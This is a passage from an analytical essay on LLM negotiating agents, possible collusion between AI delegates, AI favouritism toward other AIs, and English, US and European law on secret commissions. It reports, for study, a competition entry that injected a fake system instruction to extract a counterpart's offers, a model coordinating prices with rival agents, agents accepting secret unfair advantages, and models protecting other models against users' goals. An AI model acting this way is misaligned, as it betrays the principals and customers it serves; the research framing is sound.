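Early agreement can be the right choice. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* compares the models with ideal negotiators, who work out beforehand what the other side will accept. When an ideal buyer goes first, the seller accepts its offer in the first round, whether the buyer's demand is high or low. When the seller goes first, a buyer with high demand accepts in the first round, while a buyer with low demand makes a counteroffer that the seller accepts in the second. These four cases were equally common, so ideal negotiators would take an average of (1 + 1 + 1 + 2)/4 = 1.25 rounds to agree.

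The models took 2.98 rounds on average, ranging from 2.75 for the weakest to 3.25 for the strongest. By this standard, language models agree too slowly. However, the stronger models used the time to find better terms, and captured 98.9% of the possible surplus compared with 91.0% for the weakest.

Delay made a deal less valuable only because the prompts discounted later profits. With the mildest discount, a deal in the third round was worth 81% of the same deal in the first. Real agents exchange messages in seconds, so the researchers treat the discount as a stress test rather than an estimate of what delay would cost a business.

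A negotiation can be long without being tough. When GPT-5.2 sold to GPT-5 mini, it held out about 0.4 rounds longer than GPT-5 mini did with the roles reversed, and it earned an average of $931, compared with $680. But Qwen3-Max took 3.75 rounds against a copy of itself, more than any other model, and the seller still got less than 9% of the surplus.

### What warmth gains and loses

An MIT competition tested friendliness on a much larger scale. 278 people wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which held 180,098 negotiations, including sales of a chair, rental contracts and job offers. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, used GPT-4.5 to score each set of instructions for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (firmness and assertiveness).

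Overall, warm agents won more for their own side, created more value for both sides together and left their counterparts more satisfied. But among the rental and job negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones. Their advantage came from reaching more deals. Dominant agents won more when they reached a deal, but their talks failed more often.

Suppose a warm agent closes 90% of its negotiations and earns an average of 50 points per deal, while a cold one closes 70% and earns 60. If a failed negotiation scores zero, the warm agent averages 45 points per negotiation and the cold one 42. If both closed 98%, the cold agent would average about 59 points and the warm one 49. Warmth therefore helps most when negotiations often fail. The models in the supply-chain experiment reached agreement 98.9% of the time, so warmth could have prevented few failures.

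A delegate can be friendly and still bargain hard. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an entry called Therapist 2.0, which was instructed to build rapport and then use what it learned to extract as much value as possible. It reached deals and won good terms. An entry instructed to be ruthless did badly because other agents kept walking away.

The competition did not assign warmth at random, so people who wrote friendly instructions may also have written better ones. In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating however badly the other treats it. The competition took place in February 2025, so it provides little direct evidence about newer models.

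### Losses that fall on both principals

Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, designed a game in which two agents share a stock of materials, such as wood and stone. Each agent has private projects that earn points and need particular mixtures of these materials. The agents send up to five messages each and then order separately. If their orders add up to more than the stock, both score zero.

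Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash could each solve every version of the game alone when given all the information. But pairs of agents found the best joint result in only 70% of rounds when their goals were fully compatible, and in 33% when their goals conflicted most.

Some pairs ordered too much because they lost track of what they had agreed. Others stuck to an early proposal or divided the materials equally when an uneven division would have earned more points. Such equal divisions resemble the friendly compromise in the machinery example.

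In the rounds with the most conflict, preventing the agents from exchanging messages cut pairs' earnings from 63% of the best joint total to 18%. Pairs of different models also did better in these rounds than two copies of the same model. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini together earned 80% of the best total, compared with 64% for two copies of Sonnet and 68% for two copies of GPT-5 mini.

In the supply-chain experiment, the strongest models lost little of the joint surplus but divided it very differently from one another. When each bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer's share ranged from 38% with GPT-5.2 to 91% with Qwen3-Max. With these models, the main danger was that one principal would get much less than the other.

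### Why models give way

Li and Shi's explanation was that training on human approval makes models deferential. Qian and colleagues similarly suggest that training on cooperative conversations rewards models for avoiding friction. They also list caution and a dislike of unequal results as possible causes, but call the underlying causes "opaque".

Inject+Voss, an entry in the MIT competition, exploited this kind of obedience. It sent its counterpart a message disguised as a system instruction, asking for three offers, from opening to final, and promised that it would not see the answer. The trick helped make it the best entry at claiming value. Walsh notes that a person would probably recognise such a request as inappropriate, whereas developers design language models to follow instructions. But an agent that obeys a disguised command is not necessarily inclined to concede in ordinary haggling.

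*When LLM Agents Negotiate* argues that training on human approval cannot be a universal explanation, because models from different companies behave too differently. When models negotiated with copies of themselves, buyers won an average of 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. These differences are good evidence against a shared tendency to favour buyers, but weaker evidence against a shared tendency to please, because two equally obliging agents could agree on almost any split. A better test would compare the same model before and after that training.

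A general tendency to please also doesn't easily explain the car sales, since the same model gave way as a seller but held firm as a buyer. It may have learned from its training text that salespeople oblige their customers, but this is a guess. Qwen sellers were also unusually weak in the supply-chain experiment, so part of the pattern may be specific to Alibaba's models.

The evidence for anchoring is stronger. Besides the link between first and final prices, Yao and colleagues found that some pairs of Qwen agents kept repeating poor decisions. After a disappointing round in which their goals had been compatible, pairs that remembered the round repeated their choice in 31 of 51 cases, compared with 5 of 24 when the researchers wiped one agent's memory between rounds. The numbers are small, but the comparison suggests that remembering an earlier choice made the agents stick to it. Anchoring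 does not easily explain the results of Microsoft's market, where agents stopped looking for alternatives instead of adjusting their offers around an early number.

Models may also have learned from human writing that an even split is fair. In the supply-chain experiment, ideal negotiators would give the buyer about 13% of the surplus when delay hurt the buyer much more than the seller, but the models gave the buyer 40%. When delay hurt the seller much more, ideal negotiators would give the buyer 91%, and the models gave it 71%. A sense of fairness would move the splits closer to even in this way, but so would failing to see how much bargaining power patience provides. Fairness cannot explain Qian and colleagues' results, because the people made roughly even swaps while the models gave away more than they asked for.

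There is little evidence for another proposed cause, that a model drifts into its counterpart's role during a long conversation and begins to argue for the wrong side. When Bansal and colleagues read seven trials with the small model Qwen3-14B, they found it criticising its own mistaken actions while carrying them out. This is a kind of role confusion, but it differs from arguing for the other side. In the car sales, buyers moved away from what the seller wanted, whereas drift would have moved them towards it.

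Cosentino and colleagues give a simpler explanation, that the models can describe a good trade but cannot plan a series of offers that leads to one. This fits the failure of the models' written plans, which covered only one offer at a time. It does not explain every quick acceptance, since O'Neill and colleagues' agents made more counteroffers and won more games after a simple instruction to ask for more.

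## Whether delegates with nothing at stake can collude

The agents in those bargaining experiments had no use for the money they gave away. A principal who loses money this way may still want to know whether it counts as collusion, because the answer affects where she looks for the cause. If collusion requires the delegate to gain something, she should look for a payment. If a pattern of behaviour is enough, she should study how the delegate treats different counterparts. If other people can give a delegate a stake in the outcome, she should also examine the company that runs it.

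### The case for requiring a gain

In Tirole's theory, a side contract has to leave both parties better off. A language model has no income, owns nothing, and may not exist after the conversation ends. On this view, the counterpart can't offer it anything. The model can still be biased in the counterpart's favour, as a shop scale that reads too low favours every customer, but it can't strike a bargain with the counterpart.

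*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) defines collusion as secret collaboration that subverts a system designer's aims and "benefits the colluding parties at the expense of others".

Requiring a gain also distinguishes collusion from weak negotiation. Without that requirement, a weak negotiator would count as colluding with every opponent that negotiated a better deal.

### The case for judging behaviour

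A seller's $800 loss is the same whether or not his delegate gained from it. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) lists three usual elements of collusion: a secret agreement, an intention to work together, and a benefit to the colluders at someone else's expense. It explains that Foxabbott and colleagues dropped the first two in 2023 because the harm is the same without them and to avoid assuming that artificial systems have intentions.

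The 2026 paper goes further and does not require the agents themselves to benefit. Its example is a recent incident in which agents that OpenAI was testing harmed Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were not obviously better off afterwards, except as measured by the goals OpenAI had set for them. The paper relies instead on the harm to Hugging Face. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) similarly uses "AI collusion" for any unwanted cooperation between AI systems, and notes that intent is hard to ascribe to simple systems such as trading algorithms.

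On this view, a delegate's policy can be collusive if it weighs the counterpart's interest against its own principal's. Two delegates with such policies could, without being paid, reach the same terms as two delegates with a pact.

But this also covers plain generosity. A delegate that gives every counterpart the same extra consideration has no understanding with any of them, so its behaviour is better described as soft bargaining. The case for calling it collusion is much stronger if the delegate concedes only to counterparts that return the favour, because each delegate's policy then depends on the other's, as the terms of a tacit side contract would.

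### Stakes that other people supply

A model with no interests of its own may still act on someone else's interests. If a developer rewards a model in training for every deal it closes, training reinforces any behavior that closes deals, including making unnecessary concessions. The finished model behaves as if it benefited from reaching agreement.

The company that runs a delegate may also earn a commission. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports that major companies are already experimenting with sponsored content in AI conversations, where one model both selects and describes the products. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) argues that a buyer's assistant should not be a merchant's "commission engine", and that merchants should use separate agents whose commercial role is plain to the customer.

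A commercial interest can shape a model's advice even when the model has no information about that interest. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines a platform that profits from one product and chooses what to ask the shopper. If the platform earns more from a car with a large boot, it might ask her how much luggage she carries but not how much she drives, even though fuel costs matter more to her. The recommending model has no information about the sponsorship and follows her answers faithfully, yet it may suggest the wrong car. The study uses synthetic shoppers, so it shows that this can happen but not how much it harms real ones.

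Instructions can give a delegate a stake or remove it. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations with twelve models. A user request of about thirty tokens (words or pieces of words) removed the effect in all twelve. The study treats harmful sponsored products as an exception that still needs policymakers' attention.

*Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) cites a February 2026 report by the testing company Andon Labs that Claude Opus 4.6 had proposed common prices to rival agents in a simulated business and later wrote that "my pricing coordination worked". The task gave the agent a reason to seek profit. Higher prices would have helped the business it was running, so this was collusion against customers and not against its own principal.

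An instruction to maximise results does not fully explain why models collude. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) offered players in competitive games a secret advantage and told them it was unfair to others. Most models accepted. Without an instruction to maximise their results, some accepted far less often, while others accepted as often as before. These agents were playing for themselves and had no principal to betray.

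### Two delegates with the same demand

A simple model shows that some of these accounts predict different behaviour. Suppose a delegate demands an amount x from a surplus W and leaves the rest for its counterpart, which accepts with probability 1 − x/W. The counterpart then accepts a demand for half the surplus half the time and never accepts a demand for all of it.

A loyal delegate maximises its principal's average gain, x(1 − x/W), by demanding W/2. Now suppose that a delegate also values agreement itself, as if each deal were worth an extra β. It maximises (x + β)(1 − x/W) and demands

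x = (W − β)/2.

Another delegate puts no value on agreement but gives each dollar of the counterpart's gain a weight of λ, compared with 1 for its own principal's. It maximises [x + λ(W − x)](1 − x/W) and demands

x = W(1 − 2λ) / (2(1 − λ)).

With β = 33.3 and λ = 0.25, the two delegates make the same demand when the surplus is $100 but different demands when it is $200.

| Delegate | Demand at W = $100 | Principal's average gain | Demand at W = $200 | Principal's average gain |
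|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal | $50.0 | $25.0 | $100.0 | $50.0 |
| Values agreement, β = 33.3 | $33.3 | $22.2 | $83.3 | $48.6 |
| Weighs the counterpart's gain, λ = 0.25 | $33.3 | $22.2 | $66.7 | $44.4 |

These figures are illustrative, not estimates for any real model. They suggest that in large deals a principal should worry more about a delegate that weighs the counterpart's gain than about one that values agreement. When the surplus doubles, the average loss from valuing agreement falls from $2.80 to $1.40, because the fixed value of agreeing matters less relative to the money. The loss from weighing the counterpart's gain doubles from $2.80 to $5.60.

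Qian and colleagues describe the language models in their trading game as making "concessionary, acceptance-seeking proposals". Such proposals could reflect a high β, but an agent that offers five chips for one could equally be giving weight to the other player's gain. Changing the size of the surplus would help to distinguish these explanations.

### What the demand does not reveal

The comparison works only if β stays fixed. If closing a $200 deal felt twice as valuable as closing a $100 one, β would rise to 66.7 and both delegates would demand $66.7.

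A delegate that misjudges its chances can make the same demands as one that weighs the counterpart's gain. Suppose it believes that the counterpart will accept a demand of x from a surplus of W with probability 1 − 1.5x/W. It will then demand a third of any surplus, or $33.3 of $100 and $66.7 of $200, although it cares only about its principal. An experimenter could distinguish the two delegates by telling both the true odds. The mistaken delegate should then demand half, while the one that weighs the counterpart's gain should not change its demand. The test is useful because lack of skill is a serious rival explanation, as the car sales in Cosentino and colleagues' experiment suggested.

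Payments can also lead a delegate to make exactly the same demands as preferences would. If a delegate's operator earns 8% of the principal's gain and a secret 2% of the counterpart's, a delegate that maximises the operator's income behaves as if λ were 0.25. If the operator earns 3% of the principal's gain and a flat $1 for each deal, the delegate behaves as if β were 33.3. The principal loses the same amount whether the demands come from payments or preferences, which supports judging delegates by their behaviour. But changing the operator's pay would correct only a delegate that responds to that pay.

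An experimenter also cannot measure β or λ in one game and assume that it applies in another. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% of the time for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. If a single λ governed all of a model's choices, the more cooperative models should also have demanded less in bargaining, but they did not.

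### Further tests

Four other changes to a negotiation would help distinguish these explanations. The table gives the simplest predictions for a delegate that has been conceding too much.

| Change | Values agreement | Weighs the counterpart's gain | Has a side contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scripted program with no principal replaces the counterpart | Still concedes | Concedes less | Concedes less |
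| A different model replaces a copy of the delegate | Still concedes | Still concedes, unless it favours copies | Concedes less if the bargain depended on the copy |
| The other side offers a payment for conceding | No change | No change | Concedes more if the payment is worth having |
| The principal will read every message | No change | No change | Concedes less, or hides the bargain better |

The delegate has to know that nobody gains from the scripted program's side of the deal, or it may treat the program like any other counterpart. Disclosure is the least decisive test, because a soft delegate may also bargain harder when its principal is involved, as Pan and colleagues' agents did.

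Even a stake in imaginary points can change what a model does. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, put agents into groups with arbitrary names and asked each to divide ten points between a member of its own group and an outsider. When the agent could keep nothing, the group name alone led most models to favour their own group, typically by about 6 points. The gap fell to about 2 when the agent could keep points for itself.

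No agent could spend the points, so being told who owned them was enough to act as a stake. When a delegate concedes, its principal bears the cost. If the delegate treats its principal's money as it treats points it could not keep, it may be more willing to show favouritism than the lower figure suggests, though Chen did not test this.

### Whether models favour other AIs

A delegate could favour its counterpart simply because the counterpart is also an AI. The best-known evidence is about writing. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, asked models to choose between two descriptions of the same item, one written by a person and the other by a model. The table shows how often models and people chose GPT-4's description.

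| Item | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer products | 89% | 36% |
| Scientific papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

A buyer's delegate that prefers AI-written text might choose a car because another AI wrote the advertisement. The buyer could lose money even if her delegate gained nothing and didn't know who the seller was. However, the figures for human choices come from only 13 research assistants, and the models tested are now old. When the weaker GPT-3.5 wrote the film descriptions, models and people chose the AI versions about equally often.

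The preference may have nothing to do with loyalty to AIs. Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, pointed out that nobody told the models who wrote each text, so they might not have recognised AI authorship. In *Reply to Yu et al* (2025), Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues accepted that the models might be responding to a typical AI style. They still considered this a fault, since an advertisement's style is weak evidence of the product's quality.

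Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, used Laurito and colleagues' data to test whether models prefer their own writing to other models' writing. After allowing for some models writing more appealing text and some choosing AI text more often, the extra preference for a model's own text was 1.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance. A preference of 5 points would almost certainly have been detected. The five models seem to share a preference for AI writing, with little or no extra preference for their own.

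The evidence from job applications is more mixed. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, had several models write their own versions of 2,245 human-written résumés. Most models strongly preferred their own version to the human one. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants with human-written résumés.

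In comparisons between models, though, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 showed no consistent preference for their own résumés, while DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own over both of theirs. Telling the evaluator to ignore where a résumé came from, or combining its vote with those of smaller models, reduced the bias against human résumés by 17% to 63%. A delegate with a side contract would have less reason to follow such an instruction.

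### When models know who they are dealing with

Other researchers have told models outright whether they are dealing with AIs or people. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave 12 open-weight models questions with one correct answer, along with the same wrong answer from seven other participants. With no information about the participants, the models switched to the wrong answer 13.3% of the time. They did so 17.4% of the time when told the participants were AIs and 11.8% when told they were people. Only the increase for AIs was statistically significant.

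A majority from the model's own family also had more influence, at 16.4%, but this difference could be chance. It becomes statistically significant if one unusually suggestible small model is excluded. When the models reasoned before answering, they followed the neutral majority only 6.7% of the time, and most identity effects disappeared. A delegate that reasons about each offer may therefore be less likely to trust a counterpart just for being an AI.

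Models do not always treat people worse. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) divided 64 agents into two groups and had them allocate points between members. The agents favoured their own group when both groups consisted of AIs, but not when they learned that the other group was entirely human. This fits Soffer and colleagues' finding that models did not significantly discount human opinions. The experiment doesn't show that a delegate would protect a human principal from an AI counterpart, because none of the agents had a principal.

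*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports a stronger kind of partiality, in which models acted to protect another model even when this conflicted with the goals users had given them. This suggests that a model with nothing to gain may still side with another AI, although protecting a model is different from giving it a better price.

Chen's experiments suggest that much group favouritism is imitation. After ten rounds of play, 11 of 15 OpenAI models favoured their own group by roughly 3.5 to 8 points more than the group name alone would explain, and they also favoured strangers with the same label. When Chen gave them an invented history in which groups treated each other equally, the favouritism nearly disappeared. When the history showed their own group favouring the other side, they favoured the other side too.

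The newest models in the study, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, divided the points evenly after ordinary play. But Astra reacted strongly to an invented history of one-sided behaviour. Delegates that keep a record of past favours may therefore develop a bias that the same models would not show at a first meeting.

### Copies of the same model

Two copies of one model have a special reason to cooperate. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* explains that an agent in a prisoner's dilemma might expect a very similar opponent to make the same choice as itself, and would therefore cooperate. Hofstadter named this reasoning superrationality in 1983.

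This could help principals. In the machinery negotiation, two copies that reasoned this way would both be frank and find the 8–8 trade. The same reasoning could support a side contract, since each copy might keep its promise expecting the other to do the same. But similarity does not guarantee that copies will keep their promises to each other, and those in Wyse and colleagues' board game often broke them.

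Believing that the counterpart is a copy can increase or decrease cooperation. In *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025), pairs of models played 20 rounds of a public goods game. Each player received 10 points a round and decided how many to put into a common pot, which grew by 60% before the players split it equally. Each contributed point returned only 0.8 points to the player who gave it, but the pair earned the most if both gave everything.

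Researchers told some models that they were playing another AI agent and others that they were playing themselves, although the opponent was really a different model. When both players had instructions to put collective welfare first, GPT-4o gave 2.3 fewer points a round if it was told it faced itself. Claude Sonnet 4, with instructions to maximise its own payoff against a GPT-4o instructed to put collective welfare first, gave 3.9 more. After the researchers reworded the prompts and stopped asking for reasons, GPT-4o gave only 0.5 fewer points and Claude Sonnet 4 gave 0.3 fewer. Because the effect depended so much on wording, it is weak evidence that models consistently favour copies of themselves.

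A test with delegates would need to separate the counterpart's real identity from what the delegate believes it to be. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) does part of this by changing only the model-family labels that agents see in mixed groups. An experimenter could pair a delegate with a copy of itself and with a different model, labelling each truthfully in some runs and falsely in others. If the label changed the price, the delegate would be favouring a counterpart because of its label. If only the real identity changed the price, the cause might be a shared style or way of reasoning.

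### After the reward ends

Agents may keep colluding after they no longer have a stake in it. In October 2026, *Sticky Collusion* reported that pairs of agents that had learned to waive a rule for each other when rewarded often continued after the reward stopped, even when they knew it had stopped. Pairs that had never received the reward did not start. These agents were checking each other's work and did not represent opposed principals, so the result does not show that delegates would keep colluding against their principals.

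Habit complicates the test of removing a payment. If a delegate concedes just as much after its operator gives up a commission, the commission may still have started the habit of conceding. A better test compares that delegate with one that has never worked under the commission and has no record of deals made by a delegate that did.

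## Secret commissions and commercial bribery

A principal who sues over a secret commission often does not need to prove that it changed how the delegate bargained, which can take a careful experiment to show. Around 1900, the firm Hovenden discovered that its cigar supplier had been paying Hovenden's own buyers 2.5% of every invoice, a total of £700 on purchases of £28,000. A jury found that the prices had been fair and awarded one farthing in damages, but the Court of Appeal let Hovenden recover the whole £700.

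The UK Supreme Court recounted this case in 2025, when lenders asked it to abolish the civil wrong of bribery. It refused and kept the strict rules that go back to the cigar case. A court does not ask why the supplier paid. It presumes that the payment influenced the agent, and no evidence can rebut this. It also assumes that the price was too high by at least the amount of the bribe.

A secret commission is a benefit that an agent receives from the other side of a deal without the principal's informed consent. In English civil law it is a bribe even if nobody was dishonest. In *Just Ask for a Table*, a short request from the user stopped twelve AI models from favouring sponsored products. But a provider that owed its users a duty of loyalty could not keep a hidden commission even if it proved that its model had ignored the money.

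### An agent who profits without permission

American law starts from a similar duty. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of the case law by the American Law Institute, requires an agent to act loyally for the principal's benefit. Section 8.02 bars an agent from using the position to gain a material benefit from a third party. Section 8.03 bars an agent from being the opposing party in a deal with the principal, or acting for that party. The principal can consent to either. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of an agent who has $10,000 to buy 100 widgets, finds them for $9,000 and keeps the difference. The $1,000 belongs to the principal, even though she had approved the higher price.

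In the leading English case, a group of investors paid €211.5 million in December 2004 for the company that held a long lease on the Monte Carlo Grand Hotel. Cedar Capital, a consultancy, negotiated for them. The seller had promised Cedar €10 million if the sale went through, and the trial judge found that Cedar had not properly disclosed this to the investors.

In *FHR European Ventures LLP and others v Cedar Capital Partners LLC* (2014), the UK Supreme Court had to decide whether the investors already owned the €10 million commission or merely had a claim against Cedar for that amount. Cedar accepted that it had to pay them. The seven judges held that Cedar had received the commission on trust for the investors, so the money had belonged to them from the start. The judges thought it quite likely that the seller would have accepted less without the commission, possibly €201.5 million, but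 their decision did not depend on that. An agent who makes such a profit must hand it over whether or not the principal lost anything.

Who owns a secret commission matters most when the agent is bankrupt. Suppose an AI provider collapses with $1 million in the bank and $10 million in debts, including $200,000 in hidden commissions that it owes its users. As ordinary creditors, the users would get ten cents on the dollar, or $20,000. If the commissions belong to the users and are still identifiable, the users get the full $200,000. They can also claim whatever the provider bought with the money.

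### Why car dealers could keep their commissions

These rules protect only people whose agent owes them loyalty. In the UK Supreme Court's *Hopcraft and another v Close Brothers Limited* (2025), three sets of customers had bought cars on credit. Each dealer arranged the loan and received a commission from the lender. The customers either did not know about the commission or knew only that there might be one. They argued that the commissions were bribes.

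The Court held that only a fiduciary can take a bribe in this sense. A fiduciary is someone who has undertaken to act for another with single-minded loyalty, setting aside their own interests. According to a law report from Devereux Chambers, a contract to give impartial advice is not enough by itself, although other claims remain, such as fraud or inducing a breach of contract.

The dealers had given no such undertaking. They were selling cars for profit, as every customer knew, and finding a loan was part of making the sale. They also had no power to sign a loan agreement for the customer. Some had offered to find the best deal, but the Court did not consider this a promise to act selflessly. It compared the dealers to a wine waiter, who may give a diner good advice while working for the restaurant.

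One customer, Mr Johnson, won on other grounds. British consumer-credit law lets a court intervene when the relationship between a lender and a borrower is unfair. The commission on his loan came to 55% of the interest and fees he was due to pay. His documents said that the dealer chose from a "select panel of lenders", but one lender had the right of first refusal. He had not read them, but the Court doubted that a lender could expect an unsophisticated customer to do so, and awarded him the commission with interest. *The Motor Finance Litigation*, a forthcoming article in *Legal Studies*, argues that this statute has taken over from fiduciary law in such cases. The statute covers only credit agreements, so it would not help someone whose AI delegate bought a car for cash.

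### When the commission is a crime

A secret commission can also lead to prosecution. The United Kingdom's *Bribery Act 2010* covers bribery in business as well as in public office. New York has separate offences for giving and taking bribes, which its State Senate publishes as *Commercial bribing in the second degree* and *Commercial bribe receiving in the second degree*. The table compares the offences of taking a bribe. Its civil-law example is section 309 of Austria's Criminal Code, as it appears in JUSLINE's *§ 309 StGB Geschenkannahme und Bestechung von Bediensteten oder Beauftragten*.

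| | United Kingdom | New York | Austria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct the bribe concerns | Someone whose work calls for good faith, impartiality or trust | An employee, agent or fiduciary | An employee or agent of a business |
| What the bribe can be | A financial or other advantage | Any benefit | An advantage |
| Link to the work | Varies, but it can be enough that accepting the advantage is itself improper | An agreement or understanding that the benefit will influence the agent | The advantage is in return for a legal act, or a failure to act, that breaches a duty |
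| Longest sentence or class of offence | Ten years | Misdemeanour | Two years for the basic offence |

New York's offence becomes a felony if the benefit exceeds $1,000 and the principal loses more than $250, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. Penal Law Section 180.08*. A hidden $300 commission on one car sale would therefore be at most a misdemeanour, however much the buyer lost.

The Austrian offence covers only the employees and agents of a business, so it does not cover an agent acting for a consumer, such as a woman buying a car for herself. German law uses similar wording, according to DLA Piper's *What is the legal framework governing bribery in Germany?* (2019). French law is broader. A table from the Agence française anticorruption (2019) describes the recipient as anyone acting in a professional or social capacity. The briber faces up to five years in prison and a fine of €500,000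 or twice the proceeds, and a company faces five times the fine.

### Who is the agent?

Both sides must agree to an agency relationship, and Riedl and Desai point out that software cannot agree. It also cannot pay damages or go to prison. If a human agent with a limit of $100 spends $150, the agent may have to cover the extra $50. A language model has no money to cover it, so a court has to look for a person or company behind the delegate.

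The obvious candidate is the provider that runs it. Under the reasoning in *Hopcraft*, providers that use much the same software would be treated differently depending on their role. An assistant in a car dealer's online shop is in the wine waiter's position. A service that charges a buyer to negotiate with dealers she has never met, and can accept an offer for her, looks much more like an agent in the traditional sense. It has discretion over her affairs, and she has no reason to think that it also works for the sellers.

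A free general-purpose assistant that earns money from merchants is harder to classify. The UK Supreme Court applies an objective test, so a provider can owe a duty of loyalty even if it never considered the question. A slogan such as "your personal negotiator" would count against a provider that denied being an agent. But contract terms that are precise enough can rule out a fiduciary duty. A provider might therefore avoid the strictest rules by stating plainly that it promises no loyalty, though this could drive customers away.

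Someone who runs their own delegate may have no agent in the legal sense. The developer whose OpenClaw program got $4,200 off a car ran the software himself, and no company had clearly undertaken to bargain for him. If the dealer had offered the program a favour, the dealer would have been trying to bribe the buyer's own tool.

Providers also have many clients, which is not a breach in itself. English law allows an estate agent to represent competing sellers and keep each one's secrets, because everyone knows that estate agents work this way. Running the delegates on both sides of one sale is different, because an agent who acts for two principals whose interests may conflict needs the informed consent of both.

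### Who receives the benefit?

When sellers pay the provider, which is a company, the company or its staff could in principle count as the recipient of the benefit under all three criminal laws, although Austria's limit on whose agents it covers still applies. New York's *Definitions of terms of general use in this chapter* (2024) defines "person" to include a corporation where appropriate.

British and Austrian law also cover a benefit that goes to a third party, and New York law does so if the person bribed wanted or agreed to it. In the earlier example of two suppliers that shared a delegate, supplier A gave a retailer more time to pay, and the retailer gave supplier B a larger order in return. B's order could therefore be a bribe if someone at the provider had asked for it in return for A's concession. That condition isn't met if the delegate worked out the exchange alone, because no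 person asked for anything.

A benefit doesn't have to be money. Official notes to the *Bribery Act 2010* leave the meaning of "financial or other advantage" to the common sense of the jury or magistrates. In Germany, an advantage can be anything that improves someone's economic, legal or personal position, material or not, according to Global Anti-Bribery Guidance. A better place in a provider's search results, early access to stock or a promise of future business could all qualify, as long as some person or company is better off.

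### Whose knowledge counts?

The civil claim requires little proof of anyone's state of mind. The principal must prove that the payer knew the recipient was acting for the other party, but need not prove a corrupt purpose, a lie or any effect on the bargaining. If a car dealer's managers decide to pay a fee to a buyer's negotiating service, they know the service is acting for the buyer, even if software sends each payment.

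Liability is less clear if the dealer's delegate offers a payment without being told to. Suppose the dealer instructs it only to sell quickly, and it offers the buyer's provider $200 to close that day. The dealer's managers don't know about the offer, and the delegate has no knowledge in the legal sense. A court could treat the delegate's messages as the dealer's own, since the dealer chose to communicate through it. Otherwise a company could avoid liability by leaving its software unsupervised.

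Criminal courts have less freedom to extend the law. Under the British Act, the person who offers a bribe must intend to bring about or reward improper conduct, or must know or believe that accepting the advantage would itself be improper. A recipient can be guilty without realising that the conduct is improper, because the test is what a reasonable person in the United Kingdom would expect. But someone must have requested, agreed to or accepted the advantage. New York requires an agreement or understanding that the benefit will influence the agent. A provider that took the same 2% from every seller might argue that there was no such understanding, because it treated no seller better than another.

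A British company also commits the offence of failing to prevent bribery if a person who performs services for it bribes someone to win it business, unless it had adequate procedures to stop this. A program is probably not a "person" for this purpose, but the company that supplies it is. A seller that hires an outside negotiating service could therefore be liable for that service's bribes. A provider does not commit the offence merely because someone in its service took a bribe, since the offence concerns bribes paid for the company's benefit.

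### Consent when nobody reads the messages

A principal can allow an agent to take a commission, but only after the agent has disclosed every material fact. Courts have decided case by case what this requires. In 1873 a company director told his colleagues that he was receiving a commission but not that it was far above a stockbroker's usual rate, and the House of Lords found this inadequate. In 1990 a court found that shipowners knew enough about a shipbuilder's payments to their negotiator, a naval architect. They did not know the exact sums, but they knew that the builder paid him for each ship, and the amounts were unexceptional.

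Warning a client that an agent might receive a commission is not sufficient disclosure. In a 2007 case, a lender stated in its form to borrowers taking an £8,000 loan that it paid brokers commission "in certain circumstances", and the broker received £240. The Court of Appeal held that the warning prevented the payment from being secret, but still ordered the lender to pay compensation. In *Hopcraft*, the UK Supreme Court rejected the idea that partial disclosure could defeat a bribery claim.

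If an AI provider is a fiduciary, disclosing in its terms of service that it "may receive payments from partners" would probably fail for the same reason.

| | Price | Seller pays the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Car from the first seller | $11,000 | $50 |
| Car from the second seller | $11,200 | $400 |

If the delegate buys the second car, the provider earns $350 more and the buyer pays $200 more. To understand this, she would need to know that the commission rates differ and by roughly how much, not just that sellers pay commissions. A single fixed rate for all sellers, like a stockbroker's usual commission, would be easier to explain in advance.

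A delegate cannot give this consent for the buyer, because it would be approving its own provider's profit. If a seller offers a new commission during a negotiation, the provider has to refuse it or stop and ask the buyer. A complete log that she could read later would not be enough, because her consent has to be informed when she gives it. Mr Johnson's case suggests judges will not assume she has read every document the provider sends her.

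### A provider with a hidden commission

Riedl and Desai describe the most likely version of this case. A user asks a delegate to buy an item for less than $500. The delegate finds one seller offering it for $425 and another for $450, and chooses the $450 offer because the delegate's provider has a deal with that seller. The purchase is within the user's budget, and the user may never learn about the cheaper offer.

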